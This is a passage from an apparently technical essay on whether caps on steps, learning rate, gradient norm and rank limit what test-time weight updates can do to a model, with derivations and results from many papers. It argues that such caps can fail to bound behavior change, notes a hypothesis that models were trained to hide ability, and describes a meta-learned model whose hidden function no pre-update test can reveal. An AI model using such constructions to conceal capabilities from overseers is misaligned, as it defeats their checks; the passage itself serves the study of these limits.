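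More steps would let Adam respond to noise, because its steps get shorter when gradients conflict. But the later steps would not undo the first. If a weight's gradient is 1 at the first step and −1 at the second, the first step has length $\eta$ and the second moves the weight back by only about 5 percent of $\eta$.

Many theoretical analyses of training assume that a model responds to changes in its weights the same way before and after a step. Sukumar and Thayasiyam also checked whether a step of this size is small enough for that assumption to hold. They computed a matrix that converts a push on the model's output scores into the change that training would produce. After one step, the matrix had changed by 175 percent of its original size, and its largest eigenvalue had nearly tripled.

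Even so, the gradient step did not improve accuracy. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, choosing which copies to keep contributed 18.94 percentage points and averaging contributed 2.13. The gradient step contributed −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no update. In a related method that trains the network's own weights, the step did not improve the average prediction in any of the 54 settings tested, which covered learning rates spanning four orders of magnitude.

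So these adaptations were weak, but a small weight change does not explain why. The loss is the more likely cause, because it falls when the model becomes more confident in whatever it already favors, right or wrong. The result may not hold for better training signals. It also rests on samples of 2,000 images per dataset, which are too small to detect differences much below half a percentage point. Sukumar and Thayasiyam also rebuilt the shared procedure instead of running the original methods' code.

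### Rank limits direction, not size

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row. Gradients often have low rank even when the developer doesn't restrict it, for example in a single fully connected layer.

The layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give an output $h = Wx$. Let $\delta_i$ be the rate at which the loss rises with the output $h_i$. Raising the weight $W_{ij}$ by a small amount raises $h_i$ by that amount times $x_j$, so the gradient for that weight is $\delta_i x_j$. For the whole matrix,

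$$G = \delta\, x^\top$$

For example, if $x = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (3, -1)$, the rows of $G$ are $(3, 6)$ and $(-1, -2)$. The second row is −1/3 times the first, so $G$ has rank one, and it would still have rank one if $x$ and $\delta$ were long enough to give it millions of entries.

The norm of $G$ is the norm of $\delta$ times the norm of $x$, and neither has an upper limit. An SGD step changes the layer's output for the same input by $-\eta\,\delta\,\|x\|^2$, which is $-5\eta\,\delta$ in the example. The output for an input orthogonal to $x$, such as $(2, -1)$, stays the same. A rank-one step can therefore greatly change the layer's response to one input direction while leaving its response to all orthogonal directions unchanged.

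The gradient from a batch of $n$ examples is a sum of $n$ rank-one products, so its rank is at most $n$. The same bound holds for a text of $n$ tokens. The effective number of directions can be much smaller. In the CLIP audit, the matrix through which an image influences the update had a median effective rank of 1.08.

Under Adam, a low-rank gradient can lead to a larger maximum change in a layer's output. Suppose the first step changes every entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by 0.0001, up or down. Whatever the signs are, the step has a length of 0.41 and satisfies the same cap on steps and learning rate. If the signs come from a rank-one gradient, they also form a rank-one pattern, and the step moves the output by 0.41 for an input of length 1 that lines up with the pattern. With random signs, the step would not move the output by much more than 0.013 for any input of length 1.

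LoRA restricts the rank deliberately, and its first step shows what the restriction does to the size. With the scale $s = \alpha/r$ written out, the adapted matrix is $W = W_0 + sBA$. He and Fan (2026), in *LoRA-GA²*, give the gradients for the two thin matrices, where $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = s\, B^\top G, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = s\, G A^\top$$

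At the start $B$ is zero. The gradient for $A$ is then zero as well, so $A$ stays put and only $B$ moves. Under SGD it becomes $-\eta s\, G A^\top$. Multiplying by $A$ and by the scale gives the change to the full matrix:

$$\Delta W = sBA = -\eta\, s^2\, G A^\top A$$

The scale comes in twice, once in the gradient and once when the system adds the product to the frozen weights. Adam removes the first of these, because it ignores the size of the gradient:

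$$\Delta W = -\eta\, s\, \operatorname{sign}(G A^\top)\, A$$

If a developer doubles $\alpha$, the first step quadruples under SGD and doubles under Adam, with the same step cap, learning rate and rank.

Low rank tends to shorten an SGD step. Suppose $A$ has 16 orthogonal rows of length 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Multiplying by $A^\top A$ keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in those 16 directions. If the gradient has no special relation to them, that part has on average 16/4,096 of the squared length, or about a sixteenth of the length. But the step is also multiplied by $s^2$, which is 16 when $s$ is 4, and this cancels the reduction.

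The numbers for Adam are similar. Each of the 65,536 entries of $B$ moves by 0.0001, so the change to the full matrix has a length of $0.0256\,s$, compared with 0.41 for an Adam step on every entry of the matrix. The two are equal at $s = 16$, so a rank cap restricts the size of the change only if the developer also fixes the scale $s$.

These formulas describe only the first step. *ReGRA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes the same limit for its own SGD version. From the second step on, $A$ also changes, and the product of two growing matrices can grow faster than either. The rank of the total change can also exceed $r$ if the system merges a finished adapter into the weights and starts a new one, as some training methods do on purpose.

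A low rank doesn't necessarily make an adaptation less useful, either. Li and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter of rank 16, split it into 16 components, and tested the model with different numbers of them, starting with the largest. The model did best with only the three largest, and adding more made it worse.

### Resetting the weights or carrying them over

A cap per query limits the total change in the weights only if the system resets between queries. In the running example, with a reset after every ten steps, no weight moves more than about 0.001 from its starting value. Without resets, 1,000 queries add up to 10,000 steps. If every query pushes a weight the same way, it can move by 1, which is fifty times a typical weight of 0.02. If the pushes are independent, they add up more slowly, as in a random walk, to about 0.03, which is still larger than the typical weight. Adam's worst case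 per step also rises from about $\eta$ to $7.3\,\eta$ if the optimizer keeps its history across queries.

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens to image classifiers over runs of this kind. Its benchmark feeds a model 7.5 million images with gradually changing distortions, much as fog might turn to rain. It keeps the difficulty steady throughout each run, so that a fall in accuracy would come from the adaptation and not from harder images. At one step per batch of 64 images, a method takes about 117,000 steps.

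One of the methods was Tent, which updates the model to be more confident in its predictions without using the correct labels. A model that confidently gave every image the same label would therefore minimize Tent's loss. On the easiest of the three difficulty levels, the unadapted model classified 34.1 percent of images correctly, while the model adapted with Tent classified 3.9 percent correctly. Press and colleagues say an adapting model has collapsed when it does worse than one that never adapts.

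The paper's own method, RDumb, restores the starting weights every 1,000 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent for several methods on the same network, averaged over nine runs per difficulty level.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA, which resets 0.1% of the weights at every step | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA, which skips uncertain and repetitive images | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
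| EATA, which is ETA plus a penalty on distance from the starting weights | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb, which resets all the weights every 1,000 steps | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA and EATA are the most informative pair, because they differ only in the penalty. At medium difficulty, the penalty raised accuracy from 1.1 to 35.4 percent with the same step count. Here the distance from the starting weights mattered, and the number of steps predicted it poorly. But on a different kind of network, a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5 percent even with the penalty, below the unadapted model's 42.0, while RDumb scored 50.2.

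CoTTA shows that the way a system resets its weights matters too. It restores each weight about once every 1,000 steps on average, as often as RDumb does, but only a few at a time. At any moment most of its weights have drifted, so the model as a whole never returns to its starting point. CoTTA collapsed at all three levels. It also uses a different loss and a higher learning rate than RDumb, so resetting a few weights at a time may not be the only cause.

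A short test can miss a collapse. On an older benchmark a tenth as long, ETA showed no sign of collapse and scored 43.8 percent, compared with 18.0 percent for the unadapted model.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports the same decline for changes other than image distortions, including drawings and other renditions of familiar objects. It also found the decline in newer methods that learn from a slowly moving average of their own past weights, which should in theory have prevented it. Both that paper and *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticize RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset, when the model loses everything it has learned. A fixed reset interval may also be too short for one stream of images and too long for another.

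*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* proposes resetting only when the model appears close to collapse, and resetting only some layers, starting with those nearest the output. This makes sense for accuracy, but it gives up the simple limit on weight change, because the number of steps between resets depends on a detector and the layers that aren't reset keep their accumulated changes.

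These experiments show that many small steps can add up to a large change, even when each one is harmless by itself. The image classifiers became worse at their task, though, so the results are no evidence that accumulated steps produce a powerful optimizer.

### Step counts that grow with the input

A system that trains as it reads, like Saka's, can reset for every new text and still take a very large number of steps. In its basic form, the model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* takes one step per token, starting from weights that outer training prepared for this. These steps help the model use a long context, but they make it slow because they have to run one after another.

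Grouping tokens reduces the count. Suppose a system reads a text of 128,000 tokens with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, and clips gradients at a length of 1. The limit $\eta T c$ then depends on how many tokens share a step:

| Tokens per step | Steps | Most the weights can move (length) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,000 | 128 |
| 128 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 0.128 |

A developer could truthfully describe all three systems as taking one small step at a time. With a text of a million tokens, each limit would be about eight times as large. The user sets the number of steps through the length of the text, so a limit that the developer calculated for short prompts doesn't hold for long ones.

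A fixed total number of steps would solve this, but with a cap of ten, each step in the example would have to cover 12,800 tokens, and the model could not learn from any of those tokens until it had read them all. The developer could instead lower the learning rate in proportion to the length of the text, which would keep the limit the same but make each passage affect the weights less.

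## How much behavior changes when the weights change little

A developer who caps the steps, the learning rate and the gradient norm can guarantee that the adapted weights stay close to the starting weights. The second link is the inference that the model will therefore behave much as it did before. This is true if the weight change is small enough, because a network's outputs vary continuously with its weights. But the developer can't tell from continuity alone whether a change of 0.001 per weight is small enough.

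### The Lipschitz bound and its constant

The usual way to get from close weights to close outputs is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the outputs can change:

$$\|f_{\theta'}(x) - f_\theta(x)\| \le K\, \|\theta' - \theta\|$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of scores that a network with weights $\theta$ computes for a prompt $x$, with one score for each possible next token. The model turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If $K$ were 2, a weight change of length 0.01 could move the scores by at most 0.02, so the second link would easily hold.

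In a deep network $K$ can be enormous, because each layer can magnify a change that an earlier layer introduced. Take a network of $L$ layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch any input, and ReLU never stretches anything. If no matrix has a spectral norm above $B$, the output can grow with depth as fast as $B^L$, a bound that *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) uses in its proofs. The same reasoning covers a weight change. If the first matrix changes by $\delta$, its output changes by at most $\delta\|x\|$, and the remaining layers can stretch that difference to

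$$B^{L-1}\,\delta\,\|x\|$$

With 100 layers and $B = 1.1$, the factor $B^{L-1}$ is about 12,500. With $B = 2$, it is about $6 \times 10^{29}$.

Actual changes are nearly always far smaller than this worst case. To reach it, a change would have to line up with the direction that each later matrix stretches most, and transformers also have normalization layers that keep signals from growing this way. But nobody seems to have proven a value of $K$ for a large language model that is small enough to be useful.

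### Relative change, layer by layer

A change of 0.001 means more to a weight of 0.01 than to a weight of 10, so it makes sense to compare each layer's change with the layer's own size. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, start from a network that multiplies its input by two numbers, $f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x$. If $a$ and $b$ both grow by 1 percent, the output grows by $1.01 \times 1.01 - 1$, or 2.01 percent. For a network of $L$ layers with weight matrices $W_k$, the corresponding bound in its simplest form is

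$$\frac{\|\tilde f(x) - f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|} \le \prod_{k=1}^{L}\left(1 + \frac{\|\Delta W_k\|}{\|W_k\|}\right) - 1$$

where $\tilde f$ is the network after the change. Suppose a network has 100 layers and every layer changes by 0.1 percent. Then the output changes by at most $1.001^{100} - 1$, about 10 percent. If every layer changes by 1 percent, the limit is about 170 percent, so the new output may have nothing in common with the old one. In the earlier example of ten Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, each layer could change by up to 5 percent. The bound then allows a change 130 times as large as the original output.

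Even these figures assume an unusually well-behaved network. The full theorem multiplies the right-hand side by

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\kappa^2\right)^{L}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest amounts by which the function after each matrix can scale its input. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the most a matrix stretches any input to the least. The factor disappears only if $\alpha = \beta$ and $\kappa = 1$, where $\kappa = 1$ means that every matrix, and every change to a matrix, stretches all inputs equally. With $\kappa = 1.1$ and 100 layers, the factor is about 190 million.

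A rank-16 LoRA update is much further from the ideal. It sends most input directions to zero, so its condition number is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a little noise in the updates will often prevent this in ordinary training, but LoRA's rank limit rules out such noise. ReLU also violates the condition on $\alpha$, and the theorem covers only plain stacks of layers, without the attention used in transformers. For a language model, the product is therefore only a rough guide to how sensitivity grows with depth.

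Their experiment supports the rough guide. They trained networks of 2 and 16 layers to recognize handwritten digits and froze each one at ten points during training. At each point they moved every layer against its gradient by a chosen fraction of the layer's size. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the gradient's relative change grew roughly exponentially with that fraction. In the 2-layer network, they grew much more gradually. A slope measured at the starting weights can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a longer move in a deep network.

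A small change in the scores can also change behavior a lot. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with scores of 20 and 19, so it picks the first 73 percent of the time. Changing this pair of scores, treated as a vector, by 10 percent of its length can move them to about 18 and 21, which lowers the first token's probability to 5 percent. Small changes also build up over a long response. If the probability of each token in a 1,000-token response is multiplied by 1.01, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as probable.

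### Rescaling the weights without changing the function

The same distance in weight space can correspond to very different changes in behavior, which limits how informative a bound on distance is. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows this for ReLU networks. Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output, so multiplying all the weights of one layer by 1,000 and dividing those of the next layer by 1,000 leaves the network's function exactly the same. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) restates this for networks of any depth, where the function stays the same as long as the scaling factors multiply to 1.

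The network $f(x) = w_2 \max(w_1 x, 0)$ has one weight per layer. It computes the same function with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ as with $w_1 = 1{,}000$ and $w_2 = 0.001$, and both versions output 1 for an input of 1. Adding 0.001 to $w_2$ raises that output to 1.001 in the first version and to 2 in the second.

The gradients differ too. Dinh and colleagues prove that dividing a layer's weights by some factor multiplies its gradient by the same factor. In the second version, an SGD step on $w_2$ is 1,000 times as long, and every unit of that step has 1,000 times the effect on the output. For a sufficiently small learning rate, one step changes the output about 500,000 times as much as in the first version. Under Adam, which ignores the size of the gradient, the ratio is about 500. The two versions differ this much even though they start with identical behavior and have the same learning rate and cap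 on steps.

Measuring the relative change in each layer helps here, because a change of 0.001 is 100 percent of the rescaled $w_2$. But one can also rescale a single neuron (one entry of a layer's output) among thousands, and then a large relative change to that neuron's weights hardly affects the relative change measured for the layer. LoRA matrices can be rescaled in the same way, since doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves their product unchanged but doubles the effect of any later change to $A$.

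Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights as lopsided as those in the example, but the example shows that a limit on distance means little unless one knows the starting weights. Dinh and colleagues note that KL divergence doesn't depend on how one parametrizes the model. The KL divergence between two output distributions is the same however the weights behind them are scaled.

### Lazy training

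Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) prove in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that a model can learn something substantial with an arbitrarily small change in its weights. They multiply the model's output by a large constant $\alpha$ and choose starting weights for which the output is zero. In the simplest case, the output is $\alpha(w - 1)$ and $w$ starts at 1. To bring the output to 5, $w$ has to change by $5/\alpha$. That is half a percent if $\alpha$ is 1,000, and less if $\alpha$ is larger.

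Chizat and colleagues prove the same for a broad class of models with enough weights to fit the training data. As $\alpha$ grows, the weights move less, in proportion to $1/\alpha$, yet training still brings the loss to its minimum. In this regime, which they call lazy training, the weights stay so close to their starting point that the output depends almost linearly on the weight change throughout training.

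Very wide layers can have a similar effect, because many tiny changes add up. Suppose an output is the sum of a million inputs, each +1 or −1, multiplied by a million weights that are also +1 or −1 at random. The terms mostly cancel, so the output typically has a magnitude of about 1,000. If every weight then moves by 0.001 in the direction that raises the output, the weights change by only 0.1 percent, but the output rises by a million times 0.001, or 1,000, which is about its original size. The layerwise bound doesn't apply here, because a layer that sums a million inputs into one output maps many input vectors to zero, which violates the bound's condition on $\kappa$.

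However, useful learning doesn't usually seem to work through lazy training. When Chizat and colleagues trained image classifiers this way, accuracy on new images fell, and they doubt that lazy training explains much of the success of neural networks. Their theorems about distance also assume that the model's output starts at zero, which isn't true of a trained language model. The proofs show that small relative weight changes don't always leave behavior unchanged, but they don't show what happens near the weights of a real language model.

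### Random changes to trained language models

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight of several Qwen2.5 language models, which ranged in size from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They tested the resulting models on various tasks and measured how often a random change improved the score on each task by at least a given margin.

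The share of noisy copies that did at least as well as the original rose steadily with model size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it rose from none of the smallest model's 500 copies to 64 percent of the largest model's. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8 to 60 percent. Most copies that improved on one task got worse at others.

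These are not small weight changes by the standards of a capped adaptation. For a model with 7 billion weights, the typical length of the noise is

$$0.005 \times \sqrt{7{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 418$$

whereas ten Adam steps on 8 billion weights, in the running example, could move them by at most 89. If a typical weight is 0.02, the noise is a quarter as large as the weights themselves. So a long move in a random direction often leaves a large model's performance intact, while the constructed examples above show that a short move in the right direction can change the output greatly. Distance alone doesn't determine the effect in either case.

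Gan and Isola then built RandOpt, a training method based on random guessing. It makes 5,000 noisy copies of the model, scores them all on 200 training problems, keeps the best 50 and decides each answer by a vote among them. It takes no gradient steps. They used smaller noise here, with standard deviations of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. At the smallest setting, a typical weight moves about as far as ten Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 could move it.

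They compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods that reward a model for correct answers. All three used the same amount of training computation, with PPO taking 600 steps and GRPO 200. The table gives some of the scores in percent, including two cases where RandOpt did worse. (MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and OLMo 3 is an open model.)

| Model and task | Before training | PPO | GRPO | RandOpt |
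|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 58.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, MBPP | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.9 |
| OLMo 3 Instruct, 7 billion, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo 3 base, 7 billion, MBPP | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 40.5 |

The comparison favors RandOpt because its 50 copies vote on each answer, while the PPO and GRPO models answer only once. When the PPO and GRPO versions of OLMo 3 Instruct also used 50 votes, they reached about 79 percent on Countdown, which closed most of the gap to RandOpt's 85.0 percent. RandOpt's best single copy did much worse than the 50 together, but still clearly beat the original model.

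The improvements are also partly superficial. The GSM8K scorer rejected correct answers that didn't follow a required marker. Gan and Isola sorted the problems that the 3-billion-parameter model got right only after RandOpt. They found that 19.0 percentage points came from fixing the format of answers that were already correct, and 12.3 came from correcting wrong answers. GRPO's gains were a similar mixture.

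For the second link, though, even the formatting gains count as a change in behavior. A model that reliably puts its answer after the right marker has a different output distribution from one that doesn't, and if a program reads the answers, the consequences also differ.

In a side experiment, Gan and Isola ran GRPO for only one gradient step, computed from a very large number of sampled answers. At the best setting they tried, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 83.5 percent on GSM8K, about the same as after the usual 200 steps.

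What a given weight change can do depends on what the model learned before. RandOpt achieved nothing with an untrained network and failed to improve a very small pretrained one. Gan and Isola reproduced the pattern with small networks that learn to continue simple curves such as sine waves and straight lines. Random changes to an untrained network produced no good continuations. Changes to a network trained on many kinds of curve produced different kinds of curve, some of which fit the test well. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so there was nothing to gain.

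### Training 13 numbers

Another way to keep an adaptation small is to train very few numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, took this close to its limit with a method called TinyLoRA. For a frozen matrix $W$, the adapted version is

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\right)V^\top$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and describe the two directions in which $W$ stretches its input most. Each $P_i$ is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_i$, which set how much of each $P_i$ to add, and many of the network's matrices can share the same number. The smallest version has a single trainable number for the whole model.

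Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K by reinforcement learning, using an update of 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 26 bytes. The model's accuracy rose from 76 to 91 percent, and with 120 numbers it reached 95 percent. Supervised training, in which the model imitates written solutions, raised accuracy only to 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120.

The starting accuracy depends on the setup. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained the same model on harder problems and compared it with baseline results from earlier work, which put its GSM8K score before training at 88.2 percent. Training 13 numbers raised that score to only 91.8 percent. The gain on GSM8K was therefore 15 points in the first experiment and less than 4 in the second, and a good deal of the larger gain probably came from adjustment to the test's format. In the second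 experiment, gains were larger on harder tests such as AMC23, a mathematics competition, where the score rose from 30.0 to 54.5 percent. The average over six tests, including GSM8K, rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, compared with 55.2 percent after training all 7.6 billion weights.

This experiment tests a cap on parameters, not on steps. Morris and colleagues don't give the number of steps for the GSM8K runs, but they went through 7,500 problems three times in batches of 64, sampling four answers to each problem. That comes to about 350 steps if a batch contains 64 problems, or about 1,400 if it contains 64 answers. Either way, the training used far more steps than a typical test-time adaptation.

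Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs fewer trained parameters because the model has less information to learn. A written solution contains wording and other incidental detail, and the next-token loss trains the model to reproduce all of it. Marking four answers to a problem right or wrong provides at most 4 bits of information, all of it about success. This hypothesis isn't the only possible explanation, because the supervised runs used solutions that the model hadn't written. Morris and colleagues note that training on its own outputs might have worked differently.

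### Counting the possible adapters

A limit on the size of an update in bits does imply a limit on optimization power, and the proof is short. Suppose training can set only $b$ bits. It then has to end at one of at most $2^b$ possible adapters. Someone who picks an adapter by setting the bits at random has a probability of at least $2^{-b}$ of getting that one, and so at least the same probability of getting one as good. On Yudkowsky's scale, with a random adapter as the baseline, the power of the training is therefore at most

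$$-\log_2 2^{-b} = b \text{ bits}$$

The bound holds for any training method and any number of steps. For an update to 13 numbers of 16 bits each, it is 208 bits. Picking the best of 25,600 samples exerts at most 14.6 bits of optimization power, so even this tiny update could in principle exert far more than a very large search. For an ordinary LoRA adapter, the bound is too large to be a useful limit. Even at rank 1, the smallest possible, an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million trainable numbers, or 48 million bits. Training just one 16-bit number would still give a bound of 16 bits, which is above 14.6. Morris and colleagues raised GSM8K accuracy by about 4 points by training a single number.

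Large gains can also require very few bits of optimization. Picking the best of RandOpt's 5,000 noisy copies takes at most 12.3 bits relative to picking one at random. Specifying which 50 of the 5,000 form the final ensemble takes about 400 bits.

The weakness of the counting bound is its baseline, which is a random adapter rather than the starting model. Suppose a developer prepares two adapters. One does nothing, and the other makes the model output a secret password that the starting model would produce with probability $2^{-100}$. Choosing the second takes 1 bit of training, but its output counts as 100 bits of optimization when measured against the starting model. Those bits were in the adapter before training began. TinyLoRA builds its adapters from the frozen weights and random matrices, so nobody has hidden answers in them. If training 26 bytes greatly improves the model's mathematics,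 most of that ability must already have been in the frozen weights.

### Adding ability or bringing it out

Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems and that training mostly changes its style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) explain their results in *Tina* in nearly the same way. They used reinforcement learning to train LoRA matrices on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its score on a 30-problem mathematics competition rose from 23.3 to 43.3 percent, or six more problems. Their best version had taken 450 steps. They think LoRA quickly adapts the model to the form of reasoning that earns rewards, while leaving its knowledge mostly unchanged. Their starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, so it had plenty of knowledge for the training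 to bring out.

Some indirect evidence supports this view. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. They mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during its original training, which would make the right behavior easier to bring out. Gan and Isola also found that RandOpt's gains level off with more guesses, and they leave open whether random guessing can take a model far beyond what it could already do.

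A more specific version of the idea is that the developers trained the models to hide some of their ability, and that noise disrupts the hiding. Gan and Isola think this is unlikely because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo 3, whose training data and methods are public and show no sign of such training.

A direct test is to sample the starting model many times on each problem. If it never solves a problem in thousands of attempts but the adapted model solves it reliably, the adaptation has probably added something. Gan and Isola report a similar comparison for RandOpt, but it doesn't settle the question. They give a score for the starting models that they describe as the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 50 attempts. For the 3-billion model on Countdown, this score is 28.5 percent, about half of RandOpt's 58.4, which looks like evidence of new ability. For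 the 1.5-billion model, however, the score is 19.5 percent, while a majority vote among the starting model's answers gets 30.8. A majority vote can't be right unless at least one answer is, so the two figures can't come from the same answers.

An adaptation that makes a model succeed reliably at a task where it used to succeed one time in a million may add no knowledge, but it still counts as about 20 bits of optimization power, measured from the starting model. If the adaptation only brings out an ability the model already has, that suggests a limit on what it can achieve, since it can't draw on knowledge the model lacks. That limit depends on the starting model and rises as models improve.

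Larger models also seem to need smaller changes. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95 percent of the best performance, and Gan and Isola found that improvements near the starting weights were more common in larger models. A limit on weight change that kept a small model's behavior nearly constant may therefore be too loose for a larger one.

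## One gradient step from a starting point trained for it

A developer can train a model specifically so that a few gradient steps will improve its behavior as much as possible. A step cap may do little to limit how much test-time adaptation can optimize such a model. In the last section's experiments, neither Gan and Isola nor Morris and colleagues started from weights that had been prepared for their changes.

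### Training for the step

Meta-learning means training a system to learn well. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced its best-known form for neural networks, usually called MAML. MAML trains on many small tasks, such as telling a few new kinds of object apart after seeing one picture of each. For each task, the program takes one or a few gradient steps on a handful of examples and then measures the loss of the adapted weights on other examples from the same task. Outer training changes the starting weights to lower this second loss:

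$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{new}}\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on the first few examples of task $i$, and $L_i^{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the task's other examples. MAML minimizes the loss the weights will have after a gradient step, whereas ordinary training minimizes their current loss, so MAML requires differentiating an expression that already contains a gradient.

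Finn and colleagues describe this as making the loss on new tasks very sensitive to the weights, so that "small local changes to the parameters can lead to large improvements." The second link in the argument for a step cap assumes the opposite, that a small change in the weights produces only a small change in behavior.

A model with two weights, $u$ and $w$, shows how outer training can compensate for a low learning rate. The output is $u \cdot w$, the target is a number $y$ that varies from task to task, and the loss is half the squared error. Let the learning rate be 0.0001 and let $w$ start at 0. The gradient for $u$ is then zero, so the first step changes only $w$. With $u = 1$, the gradient for $w$ is $-y$, and one step moves the output from 0 to only $0.0001y$. With $u = 100$, the gradient for $w$ is $-100y$, so one step moves $w$ to $0.01y$ and the output to $100 \times 0.01y = y$.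 The loss after one step from $u = 100$ is zero for every task, so MAML would favor this starting point.

If the developer lowers the learning rate to 0.000001 before outer training, $u = 1{,}000$ works just as well. If the developer instead lowers it to 0.00001 after outer training, $u$ is still 100 and one step covers only a tenth of the distance to the target.

### The universality theorem

How much could one step do with the best possible starting weights? Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, proved that in principle it can do almost anything. Take one training example, with input $x$ and label $y$, and a new input $x^\star$ for which the model has to produce an output. Let $F(x, y, x^\star)$ be any continuous function of the three. Then there is a deep ReLU network with starting weights $\theta$ such that, after one gradient step on the example,

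$$f\big(x^\star;\; \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(y, f(x;\theta))\big) \approx F(x, y, x^\star)$$

The approximation can be arbitrarily close over any bounded range of inputs, even if $F$ is an absurd way to learn from an example.

The proof has to deal with the fact that one example gives each weight matrix only a rank-one update. Finn and Levine put a chain of $N$ matrices in the middle of the network. The numbers entering the chain are never negative, and neither are those passed along it, so the ReLUs between the matrices have no effect. The chain acts like a single matrix, the product of all $N$. For two matrices with gradients $G_1$ and $G_2$, the step changes the product to

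$$(W_1 - \eta G_1)(W_2 - \eta G_2) = W_1W_2 - \eta\,(G_1W_2 + W_1G_2) + \eta^2 G_1G_2$$

Both $G_1W_2$ and $W_1G_2$ have rank one, so their sum can have rank two. A product of $N$ matrices has $N$ such terms, so it can change by a matrix of rank $N$. Finn and Levine assume a small learning rate and ignore the terms in $\eta^2$ and higher powers. They expect those terms would, if anything, let the step do more.

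The updated chain now has to carry the information from the example. Part of each matrix passes features of the input forward, and a separate part passes information about the label backward during the gradient computation. At the starting weights these parts aren't connected, but the step connects them. When the new input $x^\star$ then goes through the network, the chain outputs

$$z^\star = -\eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, e(y)\, k_i(x, x^\star)$$

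The vector $e(y)$ contains the label, and the matrix $A_i$ transforms that vector. The number $k_i(x, x^\star)$ measures one kind of match between the training input and the new one. The starting weights determine every $A_i$ and $k_i$, so outer training can set both.

Finn and Levine's simplest choice is a lookup table. If the possible inputs are divided into three ranges, there are nine combinations of a range for $x$ and a range for $x^\star$. Each combination gets its own matrix in the chain and its own slot in $z^\star$. For the combination that occurs, $k_i$ is 1 and $A_i$ copies the label into the matching slot, while for the other eight $k_i$ is approximately 0. After the step, $z^\star$ has one filled slot, which contains the label multiplied by $-\eta$. The slot's position shows which ranges the two inputs fall in. Using more ranges describes the inputs more precisely.

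The output network then turns this description into the desired output. It can do this because, by an older theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. When the label part of $z$ is zero, as it is for every input before the step, the output network returns zero while still passing the label into the gradient. After the step, the label part is no longer zero, and the output network computes $F$.

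A starting model of this kind therefore outputs zero for everything. Two such models could have different functions $F$ built in, and no test of their outputs before the step could distinguish them. The switch also gets around gradient clipping. In the two-weight model, clipping at a length of 1 would keep the output below about 0.01. But a network with a switch can pass the label back through a gradient too small to be clipped, then magnify the result after the step.

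### Depth, loss function and bias input

Depth is the most demanding requirement, because the lookup table needs a matrix for every combination of ranges. If an input has ten numbers, each with ten possible ranges, there are $10^{10}$ cells for $x$ and as many for $x^\star$, so the chain needs about $10^{20}$ matrices. Finn and Levine call the proof inefficient and think a much more efficient one is likely.

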